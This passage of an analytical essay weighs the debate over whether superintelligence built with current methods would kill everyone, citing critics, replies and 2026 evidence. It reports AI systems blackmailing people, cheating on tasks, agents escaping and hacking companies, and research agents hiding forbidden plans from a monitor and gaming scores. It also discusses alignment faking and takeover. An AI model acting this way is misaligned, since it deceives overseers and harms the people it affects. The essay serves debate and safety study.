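The condition on methods changes the purpose of a halt, even though the conditional and unqualified readings may well predict the same thing for the next decade or two. On the unqualified reading, no discovery could ever make it safe to resume, and alignment research is a waste of time. The conditional reading allows that some discovery could make it safe, so it matters a good deal which discoveries would count.

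### What counts as a different method

Better training of the same kind of network doesn't count as a different method. Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to a short review of the book by the philosopher Will MacAskill. Bensinger expects a superintelligence's goals to be "an enormous mess of partly-conflicting drives" however hard its makers train it to behave well in unfamiliar situations. He argues that as an AI grows more capable, it keeps finding options its trainers never imagined, so training that steadied its goals in some respects will fail in others. He gives a small example from current chatbots, where researchers work hard to keep a model within its rules, but it breaks them when users switch to Portuguese.

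A real advance in reading a network's internals is a harder case. Bensinger imagines a general who wants to stage a coup and serves people who can read his mind. They see him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, and they tinker with his mind until he stops. But they do this while he has too few soldiers to win, and they can't find out whether the change will hold when he has enough until that happens.

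These people have a new understanding but an old technique, so on a strict reading the condition wouldn't cover an AI company in their position. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably expect its AI to kill everyone anyway. Kraus quotes their warning that people who can see a problem can't necessarily fix it.

MacAskill puts much of his hope in alignment research done by AI. People would align a system somewhat weaker than themselves, then work with it to align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Bensinger, paraphrasing a conversation with a colleague at MIRI, describes the progress that people and less-than-superhuman AIs would make during a race as "basically none". He thinks the research requires a new understanding of how intelligence works, and that weak AIs would mislead themselves about it, as people do. An AI clever enough to do the research properly could also notice that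 its own preferences differed from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people couldn't tell which of its proposed solutions were right.

None of this depends on who does the research, though. If an AI produced a sound theory of alignment, and people had good reason to believe it, a superintelligence built on that theory would fall outside the condition. Bensinger and MacAskill disagree about whether anyone could build a superintelligence this way.

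In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier doubts that methods matter to the argument at all. She points out that Yudkowsky had already reached the book's conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. He argued then that an AI improving itself into superintelligence would go through a sudden and extreme change in its values, and Soares still believed this in 2022. If they are right, she says, the danger comes from superintelligence itself, and the techniques used on earlier systems are irrelevant.

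The second half of the condition, about understanding, answers part of this. Nobody in 2006 understood how to keep a self-improving program's values fixed, so a superintelligence crafted then would have been deadly too. But Collier's history suggests that understanding matters much more to the thesis than technique. Engineers understand so little now because AIs are "grown, not crafted", but a company that went back to crafting them wouldn't be safe for that reason alone.

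Collier also says that Yudkowsky and Soares think present systems can't teach us anything. Bensinger calls a similar claim a common straw man, and says their real view is that present work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill then asked how they could be so sure it would be insufficient even with help from roughly human-level AI and the extra time people might gain by controlling such systems or making deals with them. Bensinger's case rests largely on companies' habit of patching each failure after it happens and hurrying on. That habit is a good reason to expect little from a race, but a weaker reason to think that only a halt would help.

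### Objections to the claim about current methods

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, state the conditional reading correctly and think it is false. They founded an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. They first address a list that Yudkowsky and Soares put online as evidence that current AIs have "alien drives". It includes Claude models blackmailing people and cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself MechaHitler, and chatbots encouraging delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is rare and that it is human behaviour, noting that Hitler was a real person.

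They may be right about the drives, but human drives aren't always safe. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares apparently would, should accept morally similar superintelligent AIs. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to pick visibly altruistic people and enhance them slowly, and presumably wouldn't choose someone like Hitler.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives a better reason to expect human-like motives. A model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness very early, from the human writing it trains on. By contrast, our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't aim them directly at spreading their genes. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, still thinks it quite plausible that today's models have strange motives and that more powerful ones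 will too, but he disagrees with the book about what this implies.

He argues that strange motives are a serious problem in an AI that pursues long-term outcomes of its own and has the power to bring them about. Companies could instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, much as a decent person rules out certain acts whatever they might gain. Such an AI would need to refuse only in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Image classifiers don't recognise cats quite as people do, and they make mistakes people wouldn't, but they can still be reliable enough to use.

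Carlsmith believes that Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer this kind of AI as a near-term goal but expect every attempt to build it to fail. He admits that he hasn't dealt with all the difficulties, such as an AI that keeps to its prohibitions but finds a harmful plan nobody thought to prohibit, or one that fakes good motives during training. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks relying on strange minds to turn down power is "extremely dangerous", but he is more hopeful that it would work. MacAskill suggests that a risk-averse AI might leave us alone because a takeover could fail. Bensinger replies that leaving people in charge is also risky for an AI, because they might build a rival.

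Barnett and colleagues also object to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could shape people only through their genes, which hold far less information than a brain does and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in a network directly. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like upbringing, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too. (Christian Europe condemned it for centuries and eventually came to accept it, although the change took many generations.) Bensinger replies that the book discusses these differences, and that evolution illustrates a narrower point, which is that the link between what training rewards and what a much smarter mind ends up wanting is complicated and partly accidental. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent makes that link close and predictable.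 Neither side has measured it in anything like a superintelligence.

They also reject the idea that engineers get only one try. They say that Microsoft can't easily be switched off but can't take over the world either, and that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and correct problems. Kraus also finds no clear explanation of why there should be a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to kill us. Collier thinks the argument depends on a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it, and that the book barely defends this assumption.

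Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Bensinger says that the book's Sable story assumes a gradual one, and he returns to the example of the general, who now receives one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, there is a first day on which a coup would succeed, and tests done before that day may not show what the general will do after it.

This shows that slow growth wouldn't remove the danger, but not that people would learn nothing in the meantime. Some generals overrate their chances. If AIs of middling ability likewise try things they can't do, engineers will survive the failures and be able to study them. Engineers won't get that chance if AIs wait until they can win.

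Kraus also asks whether a misaligned AI would win. He suggests that cheap language models could search a stronger AI's memory and messages for signs of plotting, and that billions of other capable AIs might oppose one that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those other AIs either, and that those AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. That answer depends on alignment being as hard as they think, so Kraus's question about who would win partly repeats his question about alignment.

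### Whether any evidence could count against it

Barnett and colleagues' main objection is that the theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could also dismiss the friendliness of a colleague who brings in home-made cookies, since poisoners also share food. Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Carlsmith makes the milder complaint that people who learn something from an AI's bad behaviour in new situations should also learn something from its good behaviour.

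The rules of probability support Carlsmith. Anyone who becomes more confident after a bad incident must become less confident if none occurs. But the two changes needn't be the same size. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the conditional claim, and thinks a serious incident in the coming year is 95% likely if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false.

- If there is an incident, their confidence rises to (0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80), or about 91%.
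- If there is none, it falls to (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20), or about 69%.

Someone who already expects incidents learns little when one happens, but would learn much more from a year without any. So Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably give little weight to most news about chatbots, as long as they would take a long run of surprisingly good news seriously. Barnett and colleagues want falsifiable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, not evidence from a superintelligence itself, which nobody could gather and publish.

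MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high, somewhere between 1% and 40%, and wants to try everything that might reduce it. He worries that stopping the leading companies would let others catch up. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned AI, told Bensinger that the claims that matter most for deciding what to do are much weaker than the one the book emphasises. Bensinger largely agreed. MIRI cares more about governments being able to slow AI down than about whether people put the risk at 20–50% or higher.

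### The evidence of 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed the year after publication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post of 16 September 2026 written with their colleague Duncan Sabien. They write that in May, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) started breaking loose within OpenAI and soon reached the internet. By July, they say, the agents were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people instead. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that OpenAI didn't begin to admit what had happened until the end of July, and that the full story was much worse than its first announcements had implied. They also repeat the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, argued among themselves and chose leaders.

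One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel (2026) interviewed an author of an independent investigation into that attack. The interview appeared under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." They also discussed what the findings mean for training smarter AIs, including any that help build their own successors.

These agents weren't superintelligent, so they don't test the thesis directly, but they do make some of the objections look weaker. When agents coordinate to get around their makers, their behavior is harder to dismiss as a rare quirk. It also counts against Kraus's hope that AIs would keep one another in check.

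Other details favour the critics. Wanting to cheat on a task is an easy motive to understand, which fits Carlsmith's observation that he had yet to see an AI go rogue for a really strange goal. The agents also acted while they were too weak to win, so engineers can study what went wrong. Bensinger, however, would expect the agents' companies to settle for a superficial patch before anyone found the cause.

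The best evidence against his "basically none" is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train small open models out of ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the score and tried again. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model or training on the test questions.

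For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which falls well below the ordinary average when one score is much lower than the others. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two tests and 7.5% on a third would score 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 42.5%. They also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

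The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also helped on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues say. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But when other agents started from the human ideas, they did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

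In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is close to one step of MacAskill's plan, in which each AI helps to align a stronger one, though Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

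Bensinger could accept all of this and still say "basically none", because he was talking about root causes. The agents worked on faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to research that people find hard to judge. An AI that concealed its aims well enough would score perfectly on such tests. The agents' methods were ordinary ways of retraining a network, so a superintelligence that had received all ten treatments would still clearly meet the condition on methods.

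A monitor caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of those eight methods reached the top three. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection, and that a more determined researcher might tamper with the scoring itself.

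### What to look for before a superintelligence exists

A fall in reported incidents would be weak evidence for either side, because reports would fall whether AIs became safer or more secretive. Tests on which the two sides predict different results would be better evidence.

The claim would be less plausible if engineers gave a model a chosen goal and another team could identify that goal from the model's internals alone. Stronger evidence against it would be a theory that predicted, before training, what a model would do when it gained options it had never had, and that stayed right through several generations of models. Repairs that lasted in much stronger successors would also be evidence against it, especially if they lasted after long training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

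Repairs that worked up to some level of ability and then failed would support Yudkowsky and Soares, as would agents that behaved well only when they could tell they were being watched. The most striking evidence would be an AI working patiently towards a goal that nobody could trace to its instructions, its task or anything in human writing, because Barnett and colleagues' "human drives" theory gives no reason to expect such an AI.

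Bensinger asks people who are counting on AI to do alignment research what result would convince them that it wasn't working, and how early they would expect to see it. Critics can fairly ask Yudkowsky and Soares the same about their own claim. MIRI comes closest to answering with its condition for ending a halt, a scientific consensus that superintelligence won't kill us. Governments could use that condition to decide when to let companies resume, but researchers would still have to work out what to measure.
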